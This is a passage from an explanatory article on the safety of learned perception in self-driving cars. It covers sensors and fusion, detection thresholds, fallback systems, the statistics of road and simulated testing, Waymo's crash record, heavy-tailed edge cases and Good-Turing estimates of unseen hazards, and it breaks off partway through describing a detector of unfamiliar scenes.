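# Safety of Machine-Learning Perception in Self-Driving Cars: Rare Situations and Fallback Systems

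## How a car's perception system works and what a fallback is

Self-driving cars, and the driver-assistance systems in many ordinary cars, steer and brake using a description of the road that software rebuilds from sensor data many times a second. The perception system produces this description, which covers the objects around the car, the lanes, and the free space ahead. It relies mostly on neural networks, which are called learned components because their behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Learning has made computer vision far more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image recognition, the error rate fell from 26 percent with older methods to under 3 percent, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). But a network with a good average score can still fail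 on a scene unlike those in its training data, and on the road a single failure can kill. Manufacturers therefore add fallbacks, which are safeguards that act when the main system fails. In 2018, two Teslas and an Uber test car crashed while driver-assistance or self-driving software was driving them, and the safeguards then in place did not prevent the collisions.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

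If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 60 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car will reach that point in four seconds at that speed. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides the driving software into sensing, perception, planning and control. It divides the part of perception that deals with other road users into detection, tracking and prediction.

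Perception starts with sensors such as the camera, which records how much light falls on each pixel. It captures colour, texture and lettering, which makes it the best of the common sensors for reading a sign or telling a pedestrian from a post. A single camera does not measure distance or speed, so software has to infer both from cues such as apparent size. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) warn in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* that in unfamiliar conditions a neural network can output a wrong distance with high confidence. Glare, darkness, fog and a dirty lens degrade the image.

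Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. If an echo returns after a time τ, the object is at range R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. For the pedestrian at 60 metres, τ is 0.4 millionths of a second. Many such measurements give an accurate three-dimensional outline but no colour. Rain and fog weaken and scatter the laser light. In experiments that Iqbal and colleagues review, the chance of detecting a distant object dropped well below 50 percent in heavy rain and dense fog.

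Radar uses radio waves, so it works much better in fog, rain and darkness. It measures an object's distance and, from the Doppler shift (the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving), how fast the object is approaching or receding. Its picture is coarse, and people reflect radio waves weakly. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists low sensitivity to stationary objects and false detections on metal as weaknesses. The pedestrian in the example is hard to pick out because someone walking straight across the road returns nearly the same Doppler shift as the lamp posts. Radar software usually filters the raw signal to suppress false alarms, but Viktor notes in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026) that this filtering can also hide why a target disappeared.

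Because sensors have different weaknesses, many cars combine data from several of them into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. Fusion introduces its own errors. If the camera has turned by one degree relative to the lidar, their measurements of sideways position differ by 1.75 metres for an object 100 metres away, and by about one metre at the pedestrian's distance. Fusion software may then pair the camera's image of the pedestrian with the wrong lidar points. According to Iqbal and colleagues, the position can look more precise than it is as a result, the predicted path can come out too narrow, and the planning software can accept an unsafe gap.

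Detection identifies part of the sensor data as an object, usually by drawing a box around it, and classification labels the object, here as "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from successive moments to give the object's speed and direction. Path prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. Planning software then computes a trajectory for the car, in this case one that slows it down, and control software turns that trajectory into brake commands.

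The braking distance determines how much time the car has for these steps. A car that brakes at a = 6 m/s² from a speed v of 15 m/s needs v²/2a, or about 19 metres, to stop, and a delay of 0.2 seconds between sensor and brake adds 3 metres. That leaves 38 of the 60 metres, or about two and a half seconds, before braking has to begin. At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, the car needs about 81 metres, so a detection at 60 metres comes too late to avoid the collision by braking alone. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the later steps receive no data about them, and the planning software computes a trajectory as if the road were empty.

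### Which steps are learned

Nearly all current systems use neural networks for detection and classification. For tracking, many still use a Kalman filter, a formula that extrapolates an object's motion and corrects the result with each new measurement. Prediction can also use simple physics, such as assuming that a pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed. But Stratil and colleagues report that learned methods dominate modern research, because physical formulas poorly capture how road users react to one another. Planning relied largely on hand-written rules for a long time.

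The systems of 2025 and 2026 increasingly merge these steps. Engineers call a system end-to-end when they train it as a whole for the final driving behaviour. In the narrowest version, a single network turns camera pixels directly into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has since become much looser, and that many current designs keep an internal representation of objects, lanes or occupied space but train it together with the planning step. Engineers train them together because separate modules lose information when one passes its output to the next. A separately trained detector may also score very well largely by finding parked cars that don't affect the car's path.

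Companies disagree about how fully to merge perception with planning and control. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, favours one network that links all three, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also trains its model end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that still outputs objects and road layout in a form that other software can check. A separate onboard layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is also AI-based, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so at most part of this safeguard works without machine learning. Waymo published both of these documents and has a commercial interest in presenting its system as safe.

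When a car's modules are separate, crash investigators can use its log to tell whether the detector missed a pedestrian or the prediction step got the pedestrian's path wrong. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering leaves no such record.

### Test sets and the detection threshold

Developers train a detector on a training set, a large collection of sensor recordings with the objects marked. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the marks. The outputs may match because the network has learned something general about pedestrians, or only because it has fitted those particular recordings. To find out which, developers measure its performance on a test set of recordings that they kept out of training.

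A good test score is evidence about scenes like those in the test set, but how far it applies to other scenes is much harder to judge. KITTI, one of the most widely used driving datasets, was recorded with one sensor configuration in a limited area, and Viktor cautions against treating results on it as evidence of robustness across modern driving conditions. The scenes in larger datasets still depend on where and when the recording cars drove. An example from drone racing shows how narrow learned skill can be. The National Academies describe a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track.

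Designers must also set a threshold for each detector. The detector gives each candidate object a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the rest of the system treats the object as real if its score is above the threshold. A false negative is a real hazard that the system misses, and a false positive is a reaction to a hazard that is not there. The table gives invented figures for one detector tested at four thresholds on 1,000 scenes with a hazard and 100,000 without.

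| Threshold | Hazards missed (of 1,000) | False alarms (in 100,000 clear scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 900 |

Moving the threshold improves one column of the table at the expense of the other. Improving both requires a better detector or more information, such as from a second sensor. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms on the road than in the table, because real hazards are rare. If one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, then over ten million scenes the detector with its threshold at 0.5 finds 990 of the 1,000 hazards and raises about 12,000 false alarms, or roughly twelve for every hazard it finds.

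Needless braking can cause a collision. For example, two cars might be travelling on a motorway at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, when the first brakes hard to a standstill because of a shadow. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car needs 45 metres more road than the first. It has only 30, so it hits the car in front. Frequent false alarms may also lead drivers to switch the function off, and it then can't brake for real hazards.

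### Who must act when the system fails

Responsibility between car and driver is usually described with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and intervene whenever the system gets something wrong, whether or not it gives a warning. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving systems (ADS), do the whole driving task. Levels 3 and 4 operate only within set conditions, while Level 5 has no such restriction. A Level 3 system may still prompt a human to take over, for instance when a snowstorm begins. At Levels 4 and 5, the system itself must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. If perception misses a pedestrian at Level 2,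 the driver is expected to brake, but a Level 4 car may have nobody in it.

People do not always perform the roles that these designs assign them. Under SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), drivers who neglect the road still have the role of driver. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States but cannot regulate, told a Senate committee that drivers are poor at monitoring automation and often disengage from the task. Level 2 thus assigns the backup role to someone likely to perform it badly.

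These set conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the system is designed for. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Tesla described it as designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic, but at that time drivers could switch it on wherever the lane markings were adequate. Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where the system is suitable.

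An edge case is a rare situation that the designers or the training data did not adequately cover. It can occur well inside the ODD. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Olson thinks unusual appearances like this are easier to handle than unusual behaviour, which requires reasoning about what people will do next. He doubts that developers can ever collect all the edge cases in advance.

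### Kinds of fallback

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most familiar automatic safeguard. It brakes without the driver when a collision appears imminent. SAE International leaves it out of the automation levels, since it intervenes only for a moment and does not change who is driving. It is one of six kinds of fallback:

- An attentive driver notices the error and takes over the steering or the brakes.
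- AEB stops or slows the car at the last moment.
- Simpler backup software, preferably on its own processor, keeps running if the main software stalls and can bring the car to a halt.
- A second sensor channel, such as radar alongside cameras, may register an object that the first has missed.
- A remote helper at an operations centre advises a car that cannot resolve a situation by itself.
- The car stops safely, which according to draft guidance for United Nations rules on ADS, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, can mean stopping in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot.

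Fallbacks do not all protect against the same failures. A car calls a remote helper or begins a safe stop only after an onboard system has detected a problem. When a detector outputs nothing for a pedestrian, there may be no sign of a problem. Then only a safeguard with its own view of the road can help: the driver, a second sensor channel, or emergency braking that does not depend on the same detector.

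Separate safeguards can fail together. Several sensors may share one processor, power supply or calibration procedure, and Viktor points out that such a system looks redundant but remains open to common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several supposedly independent layers fail at once. Two neural networks trained on similar data may likewise miss the same unusual object. A non-learned fallback, which works from explicit geometry, physics or rules, avoids that weakness because it has no training data. But it still needs sensor data, and if its only input is the main system's camera, the same glare can cause both to fail.

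## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

How much a car needs its fallbacks depends on how often its main system fails. One way to measure this is to drive the car in traffic and count the failures, and by 2016 developers were already presenting their test mileage to the US Congress. That year *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before such a count could support conclusions about deaths. The answers ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, while Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million.

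### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a tester rules out any p that would make this chance less than 5 percent, so the largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more trials.

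Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial. On American roads in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles, so a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

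It takes much longer to show that the fleet is better than human drivers, because the test then has to tell two very small rates apart. If the human rate is H and the fleet's true rate is λ, the miles needed are about

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95 percent confidence level. The 0.842 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss a real improvement half the time. The formula divides by the square of the gap H − λ, so small improvements are practically impossible to prove. Proving a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

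| What the miles should show (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a run with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Fleet's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

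Crashes and injuries are common enough to count over a practical number of test miles. But using them as a stand-in for deaths requires assuming that the software's crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes. That assumption would be wrong for a car that almost never has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed.

The estimates of how many miles it takes to show an improvement are, if anything, too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and could keep falling.

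The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that Kalra and Paddock claimed only that road testing is not enough, though some readers took their study to mean that nobody can ever test a self-driving car. It adds that a car ten times safer than a human driver would need far fewer miles. The arithmetic supports this, since a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate has a 74 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. However, the post says the first cars were unlikely to be that safe.

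### Counting camera frames

Test images are much cheaper than test miles, but showing that a detector rarely misses pedestrians can take an enormous number of them. If a detector finds the pedestrian in every one of a million independent test images, the 3/n bound puts its miss rate below 3 in a million. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each frame shows a pedestrian, the bound still allows about 0.1 misses an hour, or one in roughly nine hours of driving. To lower the bound to one miss in a million hours, the team would need 108 billion independent images with no misses.

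Real frames are not independent. At 15 metres per second, the car moves only 1.5 metres from one frame to the next, and the pedestrian is still wearing the same coat with the same low sun behind them. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. If the million images come from 5,000 recordings of 20 seconds each, a cautious tester would count 5,000 trials, and the bound becomes 6 misses in 10,000 encounters. Even this count may be too high, since many of the recordings may share a city, season or camera model.

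A single missed frame is often harmless, because the tracking software fills in the missing detection. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), point out that a run of misclassified frames can be dangerous even if each error looks insignificant. Such runs are far more likely than they would be if misses were independent, because whatever hid a pedestrian from the detector in the first frame is usually still there in the tenth. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 3 in a million, nobody would ever see ten in a row.

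The per-frame miss rate can therefore make a detector look safer or less safe than it is, because it counts many errors that don't matter and doesn't measure how often errors occur in consecutive frames. Encounters are a better unit. The car in the earlier example, with a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, had about two and a half seconds, or 25 frames, before it needed to brake. The important measure is how often the detector misses the pedestrian in all 25 frames. A test set contains far fewer encounters than images.

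### New software and old miles

A driving record is evidence about the software that produced it. Developers change that software regularly, and an update that helps with cyclists may make something else worse. On a strict reading, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero with each release. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, each release collects 32 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the record shows only that the release's death rate is below about 9 per 100 million miles, which is more than eight times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

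The strict reading probably discards too much evidence, since a new release usually has a lot in common with the last one. But the 3/n bound can't be used to work out how much of the old evidence still applies. In its published statistics, Waymo mostly pools data from all releases. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also pool data across manufacturers when they measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Recent releases have the most weight in the total because mileage has grown so fast. A bad release can still go unnoticed in the pooled record, but Waymo approves new software through an internal review with its own acceptance criteria, not on the basis of that record.

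### Waymo's record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, which seemed out of reach in 2016. However, Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release, and Waymo collected most of this evidence while its taxi service was already running.

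Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and total mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
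|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (about 3, 80 and 183), assuming the benchmark is exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

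*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside check of Waymo's record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supported the study. Operators had to report even the slightest contact in those years, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

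This check is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read such descriptions from all operators. According to the coded contact points, the automated car struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified this in only 7. Human readers may also miss such cases, although only a very strong bias would produce a threefold difference in crash rates.

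The types of crash also differ from those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found that vehicle collisions at intersections fell furthest below the human rate. Waymo's current data include 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the benchmark rate. Rear-end crashes show more directly whether a car detects what is in front of it. Among the more serious ones, Jang found that driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

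Driverless cars are involved in fewer injuries partly because about half of those that crash have nobody in them. Jang found an injury in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This comparison covers only the severity of crashes, not their number. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

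The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It is the right one for estimating how today's crash numbers would change when robotaxis replace average driving, but it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a car "safe".

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, so it is not directly comparable with RAND's 1.09 deaths. A fleet with the human rate would average 1.1 fatal crash involvements in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none. By the 3/n bound, Waymo's rate could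 be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. At the rate Teoh and colleagues give for human drivers, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles, so a separate count of Waymo's fatal crashes would begin to be informative, especially if it were zero or one.

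### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

Most test miles reveal very little because nothing dangerous happens in them. In accelerated testing, engineers simulate traffic in which dangerous encounters are far more common than on the road, then correct the result for the difference. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. That is one crash per 10 million miles, so a tester would need to drive about a billion miles to see a hundred crashes. A simulator that stages a cut-in in every run would produce about a hundred crashes in 100,000 runs. Since each run represents 10,000 miles of driving, the estimate is still one crash per 10 million miles.

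Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, the tester multiplies each simulated outcome by a weight, p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of those events on the road and q(x) is their probability in the simulator. This is easy for a single cut-in. When several vehicles react to one another over many seconds, a run's weight is the product of many such ratios, and a few runs can carry nearly all the weight. The estimate then varies widely from one batch of runs to the next. Liu and Feng report that many methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

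In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a way around part of this problem in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning. They trained a neural network to steer the surrounding vehicles into dangerous manoeuvres, and let it learn only from the moments that mattered for safety. Liu and Feng later explained that this makes the learning signal less noisy. Under some simplifying assumptions, if a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data is critical for safety and the rest contributes nothing to what the network should learn, using only the critical part reduces the signal's variance by a factor of at least 10ʳ. If one moment in a million is critical, that is at least a millionfold reduction.

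*TeraSim* (2025) describes a later simulator that fills a virtual road network with lifelike traffic and estimates a crash rate per mile. Its developers ran about 6,000 tests of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, which is about 2,000 times the human rate. A weakness this common would show up quickly in any kind of test. A reliable estimate is much harder to get for a good system that fails once in millions of miles. The developers gave the planning software the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the tests did not cover perception.

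The correction works only if the tester knows how often each encounter happens on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins happen once every 2,000 miles, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and more runs will not fix it. The simulated drivers must also behave like real ones. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate behaviour can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. To test perception, the simulator must reproduce glare, rain and reflections closely enough to fool the detector whenever the real ones would. The estimated crash rate also leaves out any kind of encounter that nobody has put into the simulator.

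### A good average and a particular situation

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the study by Teoh and colleagues. According to Smart Cities Dive, he argued that people should judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is sound advice for judging whether they reduce injuries overall, but the same data can't guarantee that a car will cope with a given rare situation.

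Suppose a situation comes up once in 50 million miles, and Waymo's software causes a serious injury every time. Its cars would meet that situation about five times in 271 million miles. Five more crashes would raise the total from 3 to 8, against 58 for human drivers. The overall reduction would still be 86 percent, even though the software had failed every time the situation came up.

If the cars had instead handled all five encounters well, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, based on the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 50 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 15 billion miles to collect them.

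The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers break crashes down by type. Teoh and colleagues found three collisions with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo's true rate could have been well below the human one or more than three times as high. More miles have since made the comparison clearer, and Waymo now counts 9 crashes with injured cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65. But "cyclist" is a very broad category, so this total is little evidence of how the cars handle a rare case within it, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder across a junction at dusk.

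Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet difficult situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled many of them badly. This inference is reasonable for situations the fleet meets every week, but weak for one it has met five times. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Despite its low overall crash rate, Waymo had to issue a recall because its cars drove past stopped school buses. Engineers could stage 299 encounters on a test track or in a simulator within days, but only for situations they had already thought of.

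## Rare situations missing from the data

When a self-driving car fails in a situation nobody thought of, developers usually add similar scenes to the training data and keep driving until the next failure. How well this works depends on how many kinds of hazard there are on the road and how rare each kind is. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrated this with two invented cases in his NASA workshop slides, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018).

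### The heavy tail

If a road network has 100 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once per million miles on average, the car meets some hazard every 10,000 miles, or about 1,000 in 10 million miles. It would meet hazards at the same rate on a network with 100,000 kinds if it met each kind once per billion miles. (These distances are a hundredth of Koopman's.)

If a car meets a kind of hazard m times on average over some distance, the chance that it never meets that kind over that distance is e⁻ᵐ. If the car meets an average of 1,000 hazards in 10 million miles, spread evenly across 100 kinds, m is 10 and the chance of missing any given kind is about 0.005 percent, so the car has almost certainly met them all. If the same 1,000 hazards are spread across 100,000 kinds, m is 0.01 and the car has met about 995 kinds, or 1 percent.

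| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hazards at the start | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | practically all | about 1% |
| Distance between hazards after a fix for every kind met | about 220 million miles | 10,100 miles |
| Average distance needed to meet every kind | 5.2 million miles | 12 billion miles |

The 100,000 kinds of situations form a heavy tail, meaning that each is very rare but together they are common enough to matter. The developers in this case do as much driving as the others and make far more repairs, but the road ends up only 1 percent safer.

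Real roads probably contain both common and rare hazards. If each group causes half of the encounters, fixing every hazard the car meets in the first 10 million miles doubles the distance between hazards to about 20,200 miles. The next 10 million miles raise it only to about 20,400. A developer who extrapolates from the early progress will greatly overestimate later gains.

Whether driving hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution is an empirical question. Koopman put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and in the abstract of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says only that a heavy tail could defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch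 them all, but he gives no count of hazards to support this.

His better argument is that ordinary things combine in a huge number of ways. Stop signs, poles and pedestrians are in every training set. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows that n independent features, each either present or absent, give 2ⁿ classes of scene. Three features give 8 classes, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. Most of these classes will be harmless, and many will call for the same response, so the number of classes is an upper limit on the number of hazards, not an estimate of it.

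### The curse of rarity

A rare hazard is also hard to learn from once it is in the data. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. Training adjusts a network in steps, each based on an average over a small batch of examples. If one frame in a million shows the hazard and a batch holds 1,000 frames, 99.9 percent of batches contain no example of it. The few useful adjustments are easily lost among the rest. Standard remedies, such as showing the network the rare examples more often, work when the common class outnumbers the rare one by up to about 1,000 to 1. Liu and Feng estimate that the ratio for safety-critical perception is often more than a million to 1.

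The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. An earlier version of Liu and Feng's paper also describes a "dilemma zone", in which a company needs to deploy its cars widely to collect the data that would make them safer, but can't do so until they are safer.

Liu and Feng consider the shape of the distribution unimportant, which seems to contradict Koopman. They are right about training, because a one-in-a-million hazard is hard to learn whether or not 100,000 others exist. But the shape matters a great deal to a developer who fixes failures one by one, as the two road networks show.

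### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can estimate how often a fleet will meet new kinds of hazards without knowing how many kinds exist. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a log holds n events, and f₁ of them are of a kind that occurs only once in the log, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind is f₁/n. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 unusual events are the only one of their kind, the next unusual event has an estimated 20 percent chance of being of a new kind.

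Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why the estimator works. A logged event would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest of the log if no other event was of the same kind. This happens exactly when its kind occurs once, so f₁/n is the share of logged events that would have been surprises.

After 10 million miles, the estimate differs greatly between Koopman's networks. With 100,000 kinds of event, about 990 of the 1,000 events are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99 percent. It is close to zero with 100 kinds, because there are almost never any such events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the method's average squared error for n events is at most about 0.62/n whatever the distribution, so the typical error with 10,000 events is below one percentage point.

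That guarantee assumes that the events are independent. If fifty cars of one fleet pass the same overturned lorry, the log contains fifty events of that kind instead of one, and the estimate is too low. Developers can reduce this error by counting each incident once.

The answer also depends on what counts as a "kind". *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to kinds that occur in the data but too rarely for a network to learn them. In a test on motion data from wearable sensors, sorting by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of the data in kinds with too few examples grew each time. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The paper reports the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions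 sorted by diagnosis, as would be expected with so few patients and so many diagnoses. Similarly, an analyst of road data will find far more new kinds of object by recording sofas and armchairs separately than by recording every unusual object as "debris".

Letting software sort the scenes can make the choice of categories less arbitrary. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to group recorded motorway traffic into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and calculated how many recordings a dataset needs before it very probably contains every category, including the imaginary one. More categories describe the traffic more exactly but require more data. By the 3/n bound, ruling out one missing category that makes up one in 10,000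 scenarios takes about 30,000 recordings. The result doesn't cover rarer categories, which account for most of the risk when the distribution has a heavy tail.

Nor does a Good-Turing estimate measure danger. If 20 percent of unusual events are new, the car may handle nearly all of them well.

### A changing world

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future events come from the same distribution as the log. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when conditions on the road come to differ from those in the data. This happens when a fleet moves to a city where residents reserve parking spaces with chairs, or when winter comes. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale, a company that sold training data, gave electric scooters as an example in a 2018 opinion piece for VentureBeat. He argued that even a nearly infinite amount of data collected that day would not prepare cars for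 everything, because people keep changing their behaviour and inventing new things.

A log recorded before the scooters arrived gives an estimate only for streets without them, however large the log is. The developer can discard old events, but that leaves fewer to count. Keeping only the latest 1,000 events raises the limit on the typical error from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

Data can also miss rare cases when driving conditions have not changed. Koopman compares severe crashes with lottery wins. A million Powerball tickets will almost certainly not include the grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292 million, even though the rules of the draw stay the same. Pal and colleagues also distinguish rarity from shift, and point out that a program that monitors for shift may correctly detect no change while the system still does badly on rare cases.

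Koopman argues that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by a self-driving car is by definition an edge case, because its training did not cover the situation well enough. Since that definition attributes every such mistake to missing data, it does not help explain any particular one. That requires evidence, such as how many similar scenes the training data contained and whether the network succeeds after training on more of them. A detection threshold or a hand-written rule can also cause a failure, and adding similar scenes to the training data would not necessarily change either.

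### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A car that recognised a scene as unlike its training data could slow down or call for help. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, propose a way to recognise such scenes. They define a corner case, their term for an edge case, by the training data. A scene is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where x is the sensor image, y is its correct label and P is the distribution of the training data. Either the image contains an unknown object in otherwise familiar surroundings, or the whole image differs, for instance because of fog. A scene stops being a corner case once the training data cover it. Earlier researchers mostly listed examples that people find difficult. One such list includes traffic jams, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in them.

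Almost every camera image is unique, so nobody can read this probability off by counting. Schmidt and colleagues estimate it from inside a neural network:

1. They train the network to label every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes, a dataset without bad weather.
2. For each training image, they average the network's internal features over the whole picture, which gives one list of numbers per image.
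3. They fit a statistical model, a mixture of bell curves, to all these lists.
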